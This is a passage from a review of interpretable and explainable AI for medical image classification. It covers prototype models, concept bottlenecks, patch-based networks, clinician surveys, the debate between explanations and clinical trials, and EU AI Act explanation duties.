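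The data came from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals and included 516 images with one of these three margin types. When the team first applied ProtoPNet without changes, it scored well but relied on parts of the image unrelated to the margin. The design therefore did not prevent shortcuts, but it made this one visible.

To correct the problem, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. Training then penalised a prototype for matching anything outside the marked area, or anything in an image with a different type of margin. The team also replaced the single best match with the average of the nine best-matching cells on a grid of 196, so that a feature could count in several places along the margin. With both changes, 94% of the area that the prototypes highlighted most strongly lay within the lesion, compared with 51% for the original ProtoPNet. The training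 rewarded this directly, so the figure mainly shows that the radiologist's marks had the intended effect.

IAIA-BL computes the risk of malignancy from its three margin scores alone, with a formula short enough to print:

m = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

probability of malignancy = 1/(1 + e^(−(m − 155)/100))

If the spiculated score rises by 10 and the others stay the same, the odds of malignancy rise by a factor of about 1.8. The same rise in the circumscribed score divides the odds by about 5. A radiologist who regards an indistinct margin as a warning sign can see from the formula that the model counts it towards "benign", and can dispute that. Barnett and colleagues fitted the formula only after training the margin scores, so that the malignancy labels could not distort the descriptions of the margin.

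The set of prototypes serves as a global explanation of the model, and experts can also edit it. The team began with 15 prototypes and kept 11. They suggest that radiologists could remove any prototype that does not correspond to a medical feature, which would change the model for all later patients.

### Concept bottlenecks

A prototype is a picture, so the clinician has to work out what the resemblance means, whereas a concept bottleneck uses findings that already have names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) with 36,369 examples from a study of people at risk of knee osteoarthritis. One part of their model takes a knee X-ray and predicts ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another part uses just those ten predictions to grade the severity of the disease from 0 to 3, so the X-ray can affect the grade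 only through the findings.

A made-up formula with two findings shows what this allows a clinician to do:

grade = 0.2 + 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

Suppose the model rates both findings at 2 on an X-ray, so the grade is 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 2.0. The radiologist decides that the supposed bone spur is an artefact and changes its rating to 0, which reduces the grade to 1.2. The radiologist can disagree with the model about this one finding, which can be checked on the film, without having to accept or reject the whole prediction.

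Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the predicted findings with readings that came mostly from a single radiologist. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. They suggest that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but say that only careful studies with people could show this. The simulation counted every correction as right, although a real clinician can also overrule a finding that the model had correct.

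The second part of their model was a small neural network, so it had no readable weights like those in the made-up formula. Users can still understand it by changing a finding and seeing how the grade changes. When the team replaced the network with a simple weighted sum, corrections helped less, and the team could not explain why.

Training also affects whether the labels on the findings can be trusted. A developer can train the two parts separately, or together with a setting that balances the accuracy of the findings against that of the grades. In one version that gave the findings very little weight, replacing the model's findings with the radiologist's made the grades slightly worse. The number labelled "bone spurs" evidently also reflected something other than bone spurs. A developer therefore has to check how accurate the findings are and whether correcting them improves the diagnosis.

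Koh and colleagues also tried a post-hoc approach. They trained an ordinary network to predict the grade, then looked for the ten findings in its internal values. The findings recovered this way had a correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' readings, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck model, which supports building the findings in from the start. Even when the post-hoc search succeeds, it gives the clinician no clear way to change one finding and recompute the grade.

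A bottleneck may also offer some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues trained models on bird images in which each species appeared against its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test images, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share features such as wing colour, so the models that predicted these features trained on each one against many backgrounds. The researchers warn that the benefit depends on which findings the developer chooses.

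The drawback is that someone has to label the findings on the training images. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes this work as expensive, slow and difficult to scale up. Detailed labels can offset some of this work by reducing the number of images needed. One of the knee models matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the images.

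### Adding up evidence from small patches

Some designs need neither prototypes nor named findings. They cut the image into small patches, score each patch separately and average the results. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, introduced a network of this type called BagNet. If eᵢ is the evidence for a class in patch i and there are N patches, the class score is

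s = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)/N

BagNet's heat map resembles a class activation map, which also adds up exactly to the score, but each of its values depends on a smaller part of the image. In a typical deep network, a layer combines each point with its immediate neighbours, so after one layer a value depends on a square three pixels wide. After two layers the square is five pixels wide, and it grows faster once the network shrinks the grid. By the last feature maps, a single cell can depend on most of the image. BagNet replaces many of these layers with ones that process each point separately, which keeps the square small. In the largest version, each value depends on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels.

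The toy pneumonia classifier in the previous section had a class activation map with the values 6, 0, −1 and −1. A patch model could produce the same four numbers and the same score. Its 6 would depend only on the top left quarter of the film and would not change if someone blacked out the rest. In a deep network, the 6 might depend partly on a hospital's marker at the bottom right, and might fall to 2 if the marker were removed. Both maps account exactly for the score, but only the patch model's map guarantees that the evidence came from the place where it appears.

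Developers can use this guarantee to find shortcuts by collecting the patches with the most evidence for each class. When Brendel and Bethge did so, they found that BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background. People who catch a tench often hold it up for a photo, so fingers predicted the label.

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, applied the approach to chest X-rays. Their model divides a 512 by 512 pixel image into 64 square patches, runs each through the same network and averages the 64 scores. They compare this to a vote in which each patch votes for the disease, votes against it or abstains, and argue that clinicians can understand a vote without knowing about gradients. The display marks evidence for the disease in red and evidence against it in blue, whereas Grad-CAM removes the negative evidence. Wienholt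 and colleagues report that the model's overall accuracy nearly matches that of the same network run on whole images.

Averaging the maps from several shifted copies of the film smooths the coarse squares and makes the picture easier to look at. But the smoothed map may no longer add up to the displayed score, which comes from one set of squares.

For diabetic eye disease, the important signs can be tiny. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a BagNet to find its early stages in retinal photographs, using overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels. An average over so many patches can hide the reason for a decision, because hundreds of faint contributions may add up to a high score. They therefore trained the network to minimise

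classification error + λ × Σ|A|

where Σ|A| is the total size of the evidence over all patches, whether for or against the disease, and λ sets how strongly to penalise it. The penalty pushes the evidence in most patches towards zero. The ophthalmologist then sees up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence, and can check each for a small bleed or a bulging blood vessel.

Patch models still do not explain why a patch received its score, since the network that scores it is as opaque as any other. This matters less when the patch is small enough to contain a single recognisable lesion. A more basic limitation is that patch models ignore how the parts of an image fit together. Brendel and Bethge note that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give BagNet more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. An enlarged heart would be difficult for a patch model,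 because radiologists judge it by comparing the heart's width with that of the chest.

Some newer designs give up part of the guarantee to deal with this. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds attention between distant parts of the image to a sparse BagNet for retinal photographs. The resulting maps located lesions more precisely than those of the plain BagNet. But attention mixes information from different patches, so a value in the map can again depend on pixels elsewhere in the image.

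Small patches can also improve prototypes, since ProtoPNet's cells have the same problem as those of a class activation map. *This actually looks like that* (2024) reports that ProtoPNet, trained on retinal images, learned prototypes that covered almost the entire retina. Proto-BagNet, a version built on BagNet, produced prototypes the size of a small lesion, so the clinician could be sure that the network had used only the displayed patch for the comparison.

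### Interpretable layers on pretrained models

Many recent designs start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images for reuse in many tasks. Developers leave this network unchanged and train a much smaller interpretable part on top of it. Rudin acknowledged that interpretable models take effort to build, and this approach reduces that effort. But only the last part of the calculation can be inspected, because the foundation model remains a black box.

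The simplest approach is to compare cases directly using the foundation model's internal values. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) does this with prototypes for images of the digestive tract. It keeps several prototypes for each class because a single average case would poorly represent a varied class, especially one such as "abnormal", which combines many different conditions.

*MedCORE* (Khan, Khan and Mahapatra, 2026) used named criteria without needing them labelled on the training images. Its model builds on BiomedCLIP, a foundation model trained on medical images and text. For skin lesions, it uses five criteria, including asymmetry, border irregularity and colour variation. Training pulls the visual evidence for each criterion towards BiomedCLIP's representation of a short written description of that criterion. The model also estimates its uncertainty about each criterion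 and gives less weight to the more uncertain ones. For example, if four criteria each have an uncertainty of 0.5 and the fifth has 2, the first four get about 24% of the weight each and the fifth gets about 5%.

MedCORE shows a heat map and a reliability score for each criterion, which is closer to how a dermatologist would discuss a lesion than a single map for the whole diagnosis. But it is not a strict concept bottleneck, because it represents each criterion as a long list of numbers instead of a single rating and blends the criteria with one another before adding them up. A dermatologist who disagrees with the model about the border therefore has no single value to correct.

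*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) focuses on differential diagnosis, the choice between two likely diagnoses, which depends on the findings that separate them. Its model uses DINOv3, a foundation model trained on everyday images, and learns 144 visual patterns without labels for them. Each pattern contributes to a class score according to how strongly it is present. Because 144 contributions are too many to weigh at once, the model sorts the patterns into a few axes, each with a group of patterns at either end.

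Suppose three axes contribute 1.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to the score for a benign keratosis, a harmless skin growth, and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 to the score for an actinic keratosis, which can become cancerous. The differences are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.3. They add up to 0.8, which is the benign diagnosis's lead if the model has no built-in preference for either class. The dermatologist can see that the first axis decided the case and that the second favoured the more worrying diagnosis. Rudin's two maps of the husky lacked this information, so they could not show why one label beat the other.

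The arithmetic is exact, but the names of the axes are less certain. Huang and colleagues used other AI models to match each end of an axis with clinical terms, and kept a term only if the match also held on a separate set of images. The names describe patterns and are not used in the calculation. The locations are also less certain than in a BagNet, because DINOv3 is a transformer and its value for one patch can contain information from the rest of the image.

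Developers can check the same axes for shortcuts. When Huang and colleagues planted a strong shortcut in the training data, its influence was concentrated on one axis. Removing that axis raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on images where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer. In real chest X-rays, the method flagged an axis that tracked the patient's position during the X-ray. The check needs a record of the suspected cue for each image, so it could miss a shortcut that nobody thought to record.

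## The case for giving clinicians a reason in every case

Heat maps and interpretable models explain a classifier's output in different ways, but supporters of both usually assume that a clinician should have an explanation for each patient. The argument for this is easiest to follow with a single case.

A radiologist is reading a mammogram that shows an oval mass. Its edge looks sharp nearly all the way round, so the radiologist puts the chance of cancer below the 2% threshold for a biopsy and plans to repeat the mammogram in six months. Then an image classifier flags the mass as malignant. The radiologist must decide whether to order a biopsy or keep to the original plan, which would leave a cancer untreated for six months if the classifier is right.

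### The argument in four steps

1. The radiologist decides about this patient and answers for the decision.
2. The classifier's average accuracy does not show whether this flag is one of its errors.
3. A reason that the radiologist can compare with the mammogram could show it.
4. The classifier should therefore give a local explanation with every prediction.

Few people dispute that radiologists are professionally accountable for their judgements, which is the first step in the argument. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that they remain accountable, although hospitals and manufacturers may share the legal liability when AI causes harm.

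The second step is that a classifier's success rate across a group cannot show whether it is right about a particular patient. Suppose a classifier flags 100 masses that radiologists had read as benign, and 10 turn out to be cancers. The developer could report this rate separately for dense breasts or for one make of scanner, which would make it more relevant to the patient. But it would still describe a group, and the radiologist would not know whether this patient's mass was one of the 10 cancers or one of the 90 false alarms.

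Step 3 is the one that needs evidence. For a reason to expose errors, it has to look wrong to the radiologist much more often when the flag is false than when it is right. These made-up figures show how large the difference must be:

| How well the reasons separate the flags | Cancers whose reason looks wrong (of 10) | False alarms whose reason looks wrong (of 90) | Chance of cancer when the reason looks wrong |
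|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 1 | 72 | 1 in 73, or 1.4% |
| Moderately | 2 | 60 | 2 in 62, or 3.2% |
| Not at all | 5 | 45 | 5 in 50, or 10% |

In the top row, a reason that looks wrong brings the chance of cancer below 2%. The radiologist could spare 72 patients an unnecessary biopsy, but would delay one cancer diagnosis. The middle row shows that an explanation can be informative without changing any decision. There, 3.2% is above the threshold, so every patient would have a biopsy, just as they would if the classifier gave no reasons.

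A reason's usefulness depends largely on how it describes the mass. A bright spot over the mass would look right whether the mass was cancerous or harmless, so the spot's location would help only with flags triggered by something else, such as a fold of skin. If the classifier reported a spiculated lower edge, the radiologist could look there for fine radiating lines. The radiologist would have grounds to doubt the flag if there were none, or to order a biopsy if the first reading had missed them. This check also requires that the classifier used the reason it reported. Critics who would rather rely on clinical testing doubt that explanations of single predictions can meet these conditions.

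Even if they can, the fourth step does not necessarily follow, because reading an explanation takes time, and a hospital might catch more errors by using that time for a second reader. The argument is strongest for cases like this one, where the radiologist's reading differs from the classifier's output and the decision depends on which is correct.

### What clinicians ask for

In 2019, Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed 10 clinicians from intensive care and emergency departments about what they understood by explainability and which kinds of explanation suited their needs. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) say that this study guided their own survey, but point out that images raise further questions, such as how to show a subtle feature precisely.

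The 30-question questionnaire went to radiologists at several hospitals in one city. The 46 respondents included 20 residents and about 14 radiologists with more than ten years' experience. About half had no significant experience with machine learning. Forty-two of the 46 called explainability a precondition for trusting a model.

One question put respondents in the position of the radiologist with the breast mass, whose diagnosis the model contradicts. Only three said they would not trust the model's diagnosis at all. Most said they would look for more information first, and 16 residents and 10 senior radiologists would examine the model's explanation. Many senior radiologists would also ask a colleague or consult the literature. These answers show that clinicians expect to use explanations as the argument assumes, but not that doing so would lead them to the right decision.

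Respondents could choose several things that make a model explainable. They most often chose predictions that rest on relevant image features, which 70% of residents and 86% of senior radiologists selected. Heat maps were next, at 65% and 79%. Standard radiological terms and scoring systems, such as BI-RADS for breast imaging, were chosen by 86% of the senior radiologists and none of the residents. Because the groups were so small and the split so extreme, the residents may simply have understood this option differently.

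The same radiologists also gave answers that support the opposing view. They judge a model's output first by its performance, then by its confidence, and then by the quality of its explanations. Testing at other hospitals was crucial to 78% of them, and prospective testing to 74%. Most said that a model without explanations could still have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. These answers suggest that radiologists want explanations but might give them up for good enough test results. They wanted AI mainly for routine work, where an explanation has to be quick to read, and for flagging urgent cases. Very few chose help with rare or difficult diagnoses.

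Surgeons in another survey were less keen on heat maps. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surveyed 47 neurosurgeons in 12 countries, most of them in Britain or the United States. The task was to recognise anatomy during surgery on the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain, close to vital nerves and arteries. Each surgeon saw the same still image from an operation, in which an AI system had outlined the important structures. They saw five kinds of explanation with the image, in random order, and rated each on five statements, such as that it was useful or sufficiently detailed.

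| Explanation | What it shows | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | How certain the model is about each part of an outline | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | A percentage for each structure | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the view resembles the training images | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | The two most similar training images | 3.68 |
| Heat map | Which regions mattered most to the model | 3.62 |

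When the surgeons ranked the explanations, the two certainty displays again came top and the heat map came second to last, above the nearest neighbours. They did not rank the heat map significantly higher than the outlines with no explanation. The order at the bottom is uncertain because the ratings of the heat map, the similar images and the similarity score did not differ statistically significantly. One surgeon complained that with the heat map "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others said it emphasised obvious boundaries over the transitional areas where surgery is most dangerous.

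The certainty displays had problems too. One surgeon asked whether 75% certainty was good enough to drill next to the carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Another expected to judge a score of 80% against the others on the screen, accepting it if they were in the 60s and rejecting it if they were in the 90s.

The two surveys may conflict less than they seem to. Ketabi and colleagues let people choose as many explanations as they liked, while Khan and colleagues made them rank the options. Ketabi and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not design their questionnaire to treat a model's confidence as a main type of explanation, so respondents could not prefer it to a heat map. The tasks also differ, since a surgeon finding the edge of an artery needs to know how far to trust each part of an outline, while the radiologist with the breast mass needs to know why the classifier disagrees.

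Both surveys measured preferences. Khan and colleagues drew their displays with illustration software, using invented but plausible values, so the surgeons judged the idea of a heat map, not the output of Grad-CAM. Khan and colleagues also warn that people may be satisfied with an explanation they only partly understand. In an earlier study by Jin and colleagues (2022), which Ketabi and colleagues summarise, six neurosurgeons assessed 16 heat-map methods for grading brain tumours by how well the marked areas matched their own judgement, which measures only plausibility. None of this shows that explanations improve decisions. To test that, researchers need reader studies in which some of the AI system's suggestions are wrong.

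### What a usable reason would contain

The surveys suggest that clinicians want to know several things at once. For the breast mass, the radiologist could use answers to five questions, and each type of explanation provides only some of them.

| Question | Grad-CAM | Prototype model | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which finding set off the flag: the mass, or calcium specks elsewhere? | No, only the label "malignant" | Only if the prototypes have medical labels | Yes, if the finding is on the model's list |
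| Where is it? | Yes, roughly | Yes | Not without an added map |
| Which features count towards cancer? | No | Partly, by showing a similar image | Yes, by name |
| What counts against cancer? | Not in the usual overlay | Partly, by showing benign matches | Yes, if the formula is readable |
| How reliable is this prediction? | No | No | No |

Grad-CAM would probably highlight the mass. The radiologist has already seen the mass and judged it benign, so the map would not resolve the disagreement.

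A prototype model might display the lower edge of the mass beside a stored picture of a spiculated margin. The radiologist could see whether the two edges look alike, but not whether the model matched them by their fine lines or their brightness. A concept bottleneck might give the mass a high value for "spiculated" and a low one for "circumscribed". The radiologist could dispute these values, but would have to search the whole edge for whatever produced them. Developers can combine the approaches, as in IAIA-BL, the mammography model described earlier. For findings at the margin, a radiologist can use it to answer the first four questions at least in part.

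A counterfactual explanation can also reveal what counts against cancer, by showing how the image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. For this patient, it might show the mammogram altered so that the lesion has a smoother lower edge, a version the classifier would call benign. In Ketabi and colleagues' survey, 33% of the radiologists chose counterfactuals, fewer than chose any other option.

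None of the three designs addresses reliability, which mattered most to the surgeons. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* treats uncertainty estimates as a complement to explanations. A deep ensemble estimates uncertainty by training several models separately and comparing their outputs. If five models assign the breast mass probabilities of 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 72%, the average is 70% and the models agree. If they assign 30%, 55%, 75%, 92% and 98%, the average is also 70%, but the answer depends heavily on which model the hospital uses. Monte Carlo dropout, which uses less computation, runs one model repeatedly with different parts switched off at random and measures how much the answers vary.

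When the models disagree, the radiologist knows to be careful but not what to look for on the film. Agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because models trained on the same images can all learn the same shortcut. The review also warns that a system cannot detect whether its uncertainty estimates remain trustworthy in a new clinical setting.

### Whether the law requires a reason

A law could require manufacturers to give a reason for each case, whatever the experiments show. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to doing so. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by a law listed in Annex I of the Act and needs an outside body's assessment. Or it can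 have a use listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare.

Medical devices come under Annex I. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing, who puts the line at roughly Class IIa and above in the EU's device classes and gives software that analyses scans to diagnose disease as an example. The classifier that flagged the breast mass would therefore be high-risk. Three articles of the Act bear on whether it must explain itself:

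| Article | Who benefits | What it requires | Does it require a reason for each prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The hospital | A system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output, with instructions | Not expressly |
| 14 | The person overseeing the system | The ability to interpret an output correctly and to disregard it | Not expressly |
| 86 | The affected person | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision | Yes, for a decision, but only for uses in Annex III |

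Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a manufacturer whose classifier has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe. According to *Recital 72*, these rules are meant to help hospitals and other users understand how a system works and evaluate it. A global explanation might achieve that.

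The European Commission's text of *Article 14* is closer to the argument for local explanations. The person overseeing a system must be able to disregard its output "in any particular situation" and to interpret it correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. The radiologist can therefore reject the flag, but the article does not require the classifier to supply grounds for doing so.

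Only the European Commission's text of *Article 86* creates a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The right belongs to the patient, not the radiologist, and applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the patient considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Even where it applies, a hospital might satisfy it by telling the patient that software flagged the mass, that a radiologist agreed, and why the radiologist recommended a biopsy. The wording does not require a heat map or a list of features.

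The official text limits this right to systems listed in Annex III and does not explicitly exclude medical devices. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* states that the right does not apply to medical devices, which is correct for the breast classifier and any other device that is high-risk only through Annex I, but too simple as a general rule because Annex III includes emergency patient triage. The draft guidelines, as Eglovitch quotes them, say that triage systems may also be medical devices, and would classify those that meet the Annex I conditions under Annex I. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* place emergency triage systems in Annex III when they perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis, along with a public authority's system that decides who is eligible for a mammogram. A woman refused a mammogram by such a system could therefore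 have a right to an explanation, while a woman whose mammogram was flagged by diagnostic software might not.

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, including medical devices. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The regulation does not postpone Article 86, but the right in that article depends on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules for Annex III do not apply until December 2027.

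The duties may also shrink before they take effect. The regulation lets the Commission limit them where product law already gives equivalent protection. Eglovitch describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would handle AI requirements mainly within the rules for medical devices.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, predates Article 86 and covers certain forms of automated decision-making. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cautions against reading it as a right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, regards the GDPR right as equivalent and expects it to limit Article 86's practical effect. In the breast case, a radiologist reads the film and makes the decision, so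 rules about automated decisions fit it poorly.

Providing explanations does not change whether the FDA regulates an imaging classifier. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from device regulation, but according to the same review, the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, however transparent it is. The 2024 transparency principles are not binding, and neither are the 2021 principles for good machine learning practice from the same three regulators. According to the review, both sets recommend providing information about the device in general, such as its training data and how the manufacturer monitors it after release. This information would help a hospital decide whether to buy the breast classifier, but the radiologist could not use it to find out why the classifier flagged this mass.

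## The case for relying on clinical testing instead of explanations

Some researchers agree that the radiologist needs to know whether to trust the flag on the breast mass, but deny that an explanation can establish this. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods are a false hope for health care. They argued that these methods can roughly describe how a model works in general but cannot reassure a clinician about an individual patient, so hospitals should rely on thorough testing instead. Hatherley and colleagues defend heat maps, but credit Ghassemi and her colleagues with the point that explaining how a model reached an answer does not show that anyone should accept it.

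*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for AI in general. Its 49 authors, including Ghassemi, want experts to test and certify what a system does instead of explaining it to users. They criticize only post-hoc explanations, and accept that developers can use them to find faults.

### A location without a reason

Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia, and Grad-CAM marks the lower part of the right lung. That area contains a faint opacity, the edge of the heart and the fine texture of the blood vessels. The network may have responded to any of these, and the map could look the same in each case. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia will notice the opacity and probably assume that the network responded to it.

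Afroogh and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They add that pathologists may interpret an ambiguous map using their own assumptions and attribute human reasoning to the model.

Even a class activation map that accounts exactly for the score gives each cell a number and does not name a finding. As the philosopher Thomas Grote writes in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), heat maps show clinicians "where to look but not what to see". When a map marks an area that plays no part in the usual diagnostic criteria, the clinician cannot tell whether the network has picked up an artefact or a sign of disease not yet known to medicine.

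The argument is weaker when the marked area is clearly irrelevant, such as the shoulder, because the radiologist can then doubt the flag without knowing which feature caused it.

### Explanations as rationalisations

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that a post-hoc method produces a rationale for a prediction, which need not be the reason behind it. They call the result "ersatz understanding", because users wrongly believe that they now understand the model better. An explanation could therefore leave a radiologist worse off than a score alone, which gives no false impression of insight. If a hospital investigated why the classifier missed a cancer, a rationale that only approximates the computation might also lead investigators to the wrong cause.

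Like Rudin, Babic and colleagues are mainly criticising the use of a second model that imitates the first, so their charge of rationalisation only partly applies to Grad-CAM. With a heat map, the viewer does much of the rationalising, by taking a bright patch over the lung to mean that the network detected the opacity.

A rationale can make a wrong answer look well supported. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes an example from IBM's Watson, a program that recommended cancer treatments. For a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a drug that doctors use only when it has, and cited a study showing that the drug works. The mistake was obvious because the recommendation contradicted a known fact about the patient. A heat map doesn't contain a statement that a radiologist could check in this way.

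Santa Clara University concludes that developers should build interpretable models and validate them. Rudin also accepts the criticism of post-hoc explanations, but sees it as a reason to replace black-box models rather than to stop asking for explanations. Babic and colleagues partly agree. They would require interpretable models where software helps allocate scarce resources such as dialysis machines, because fairness calls for an open procedure even if some accuracy is lost, but they put accuracy first for diagnosis.

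They also assume that requiring interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning, which overlooks interpretable deep networks such as ProtoPNet and BagNet. Much of their disagreement with Rudin therefore depends on how much accuracy these networks lose on medical images.

### The comparison with medicines

The main philosophical argument for testing comes from Alex John London (2019). As Grote explains it, medicine and machine learning both produce tools that work before anyone can explain why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of paracetamol (acetaminophen), which clinical testing has shown to work even though researchers still do not fully understand its mechanism.

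Evidence-based medicine, the leading approach to judging treatments, ranks expert opinion at the bottom and randomised trials at or near the top. It counts knowledge of biological mechanisms only as indirect evidence. One reason for this ranking is that convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

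London concludes that hospitals should judge classifiers by the same standard as other medical interventions, preferably with randomised trials. A model that passes can remain opaque, and requiring an explanation of how it works would be a double standard, because nobody requires one for drugs. Babic and colleagues add that many physicians know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe and rely on the FDA's approval and the scrutiny of other experts.

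In a trial of the breast classifier, researchers could randomly assign women to have their mammograms read with or without it, then compare how many cancers the radiologists found and how many unnecessary biopsies they ordered. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, severity of disease and other relevant ways, so the researchers can attribute a difference in results to the classifier. Because the trial tests radiologists and software together, its results also include the harm done when radiologists accept wrong flags or ignore correct ones.

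On this view, an explanation is valuable only if it leads to better care, and a trial can test that too. A third group of radiologists could use the classifier with heat maps. If they found more cancers or ordered fewer unnecessary biopsies, supporters of testing would have good reason to keep the maps.

This standard is stricter than the one regulators usually apply. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that the FDA had cleared most AI devices through its 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but usually doesn't have to run a clinical trial. Turning off the heat maps on such a device does not give a hospital the evidence that London asks for.

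Some supporters of testing go further and call it a "lethal prejudice" to put interpretability before accuracy, since a less accurate model misses more disease. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024), in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. An accurate classifier does little good if radiologists ignore it. But Ketabi and colleagues' survey suggests that good test results might overcome some of this reluctance.

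### Where the comparison breaks down

Grote's main objection is that the results of drug trials transfer to new settings more easily than those of classifier trials. Philosophers dispute how well drug results transfer, but a tablet at least has the same ingredients in every hospital. A classifier depends on images each hospital takes with its own equipment, and its performance can drop sharply at another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many photographs that the system could not grade.

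A successful trial does not guarantee that a classifier will keep working after a hospital buys a new scanner. Supporters of testing can answer that the hospital should then test it again, and that an explanation may not reveal the problem either. Grote partly agrees about explanations. Heat maps can expose glaring shortcuts, but each one explains only a single image. Even a developer who understands the whole model needs outside information, such as how the hospital's patients have changed, to anticipate a shift in the data.

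A second objection is that good overall performance does not guarantee a correct answer for a particular patient. Grote notes that drug trials have a similar limit. Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify an AI system's output before others rely on it, much as patients rely on physicians and pharmacists. This may work for patients, but the radiologist is the expert and often cannot verify the system's flag on the breast mass without ordering the biopsy in question.

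Grote also objects that London's approach leaves clinicians mostly deferring to the model, which makes it harder to decide on treatment together with the patient. This objection may not apply to every unexplained tool. In a 2025 review of the arguments for and against explainability, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

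The philosophers Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend a broader version of the argument for relying on testing. They base trust in a model on validation, robustness checks, its record in earlier use and expert knowledge. Grote considers this promising but too vague to apply. Durán and Jongsma's formal definition only requires a reliable model to be more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a poor predecessor would count as reliable.

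Grote is nearly as demanding about interpretable models. He doubts that very simple models, such as decision trees, can replace deep networks in medical imaging. He prefers deep networks with interpretable parts, such as Barnett and colleagues' mammography model, and would accept weaker results on standard tests for stable performance across hospitals. But he points out that researchers still have to show that such models reduce diagnostic errors. He also questions whether an attention map built into a network's last layers is more faithful or robust than one added afterwards. His preference for interpretable design depends partly on the kind of evidence that London wants for black boxes.

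### What the clinician would see instead

If hospitals removed the heat map, the screen could show other information that helps the radiologist decide how much weight to give the flag. The messages below are invented examples for the breast mass.

| Display | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Local performance | "Here, 10 of the last 100 flagged masses that radiologists had read as benign were cancers." | Follow-up of patients at this hospital, repeated after changes to the software or equipment |
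| Calibrated confidence | "Of masses with this score, 30% are cancers." | Enough local cases with known outcomes to check and correct the probabilities |
| Unusual-image warning | "This image differs from those used to develop the classifier." | A tested measure of difference, a cut-off and someone to read the rejected images |

Supporters of explanations often want some of this information too. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) counts a confidence rating as a form of explainability, alongside heat maps and prototypes. The review *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* recommends that developers report explanations together with the model's uncertainty or an option for the model to decline to answer, and that interpretability never replace prospective clinical validation.

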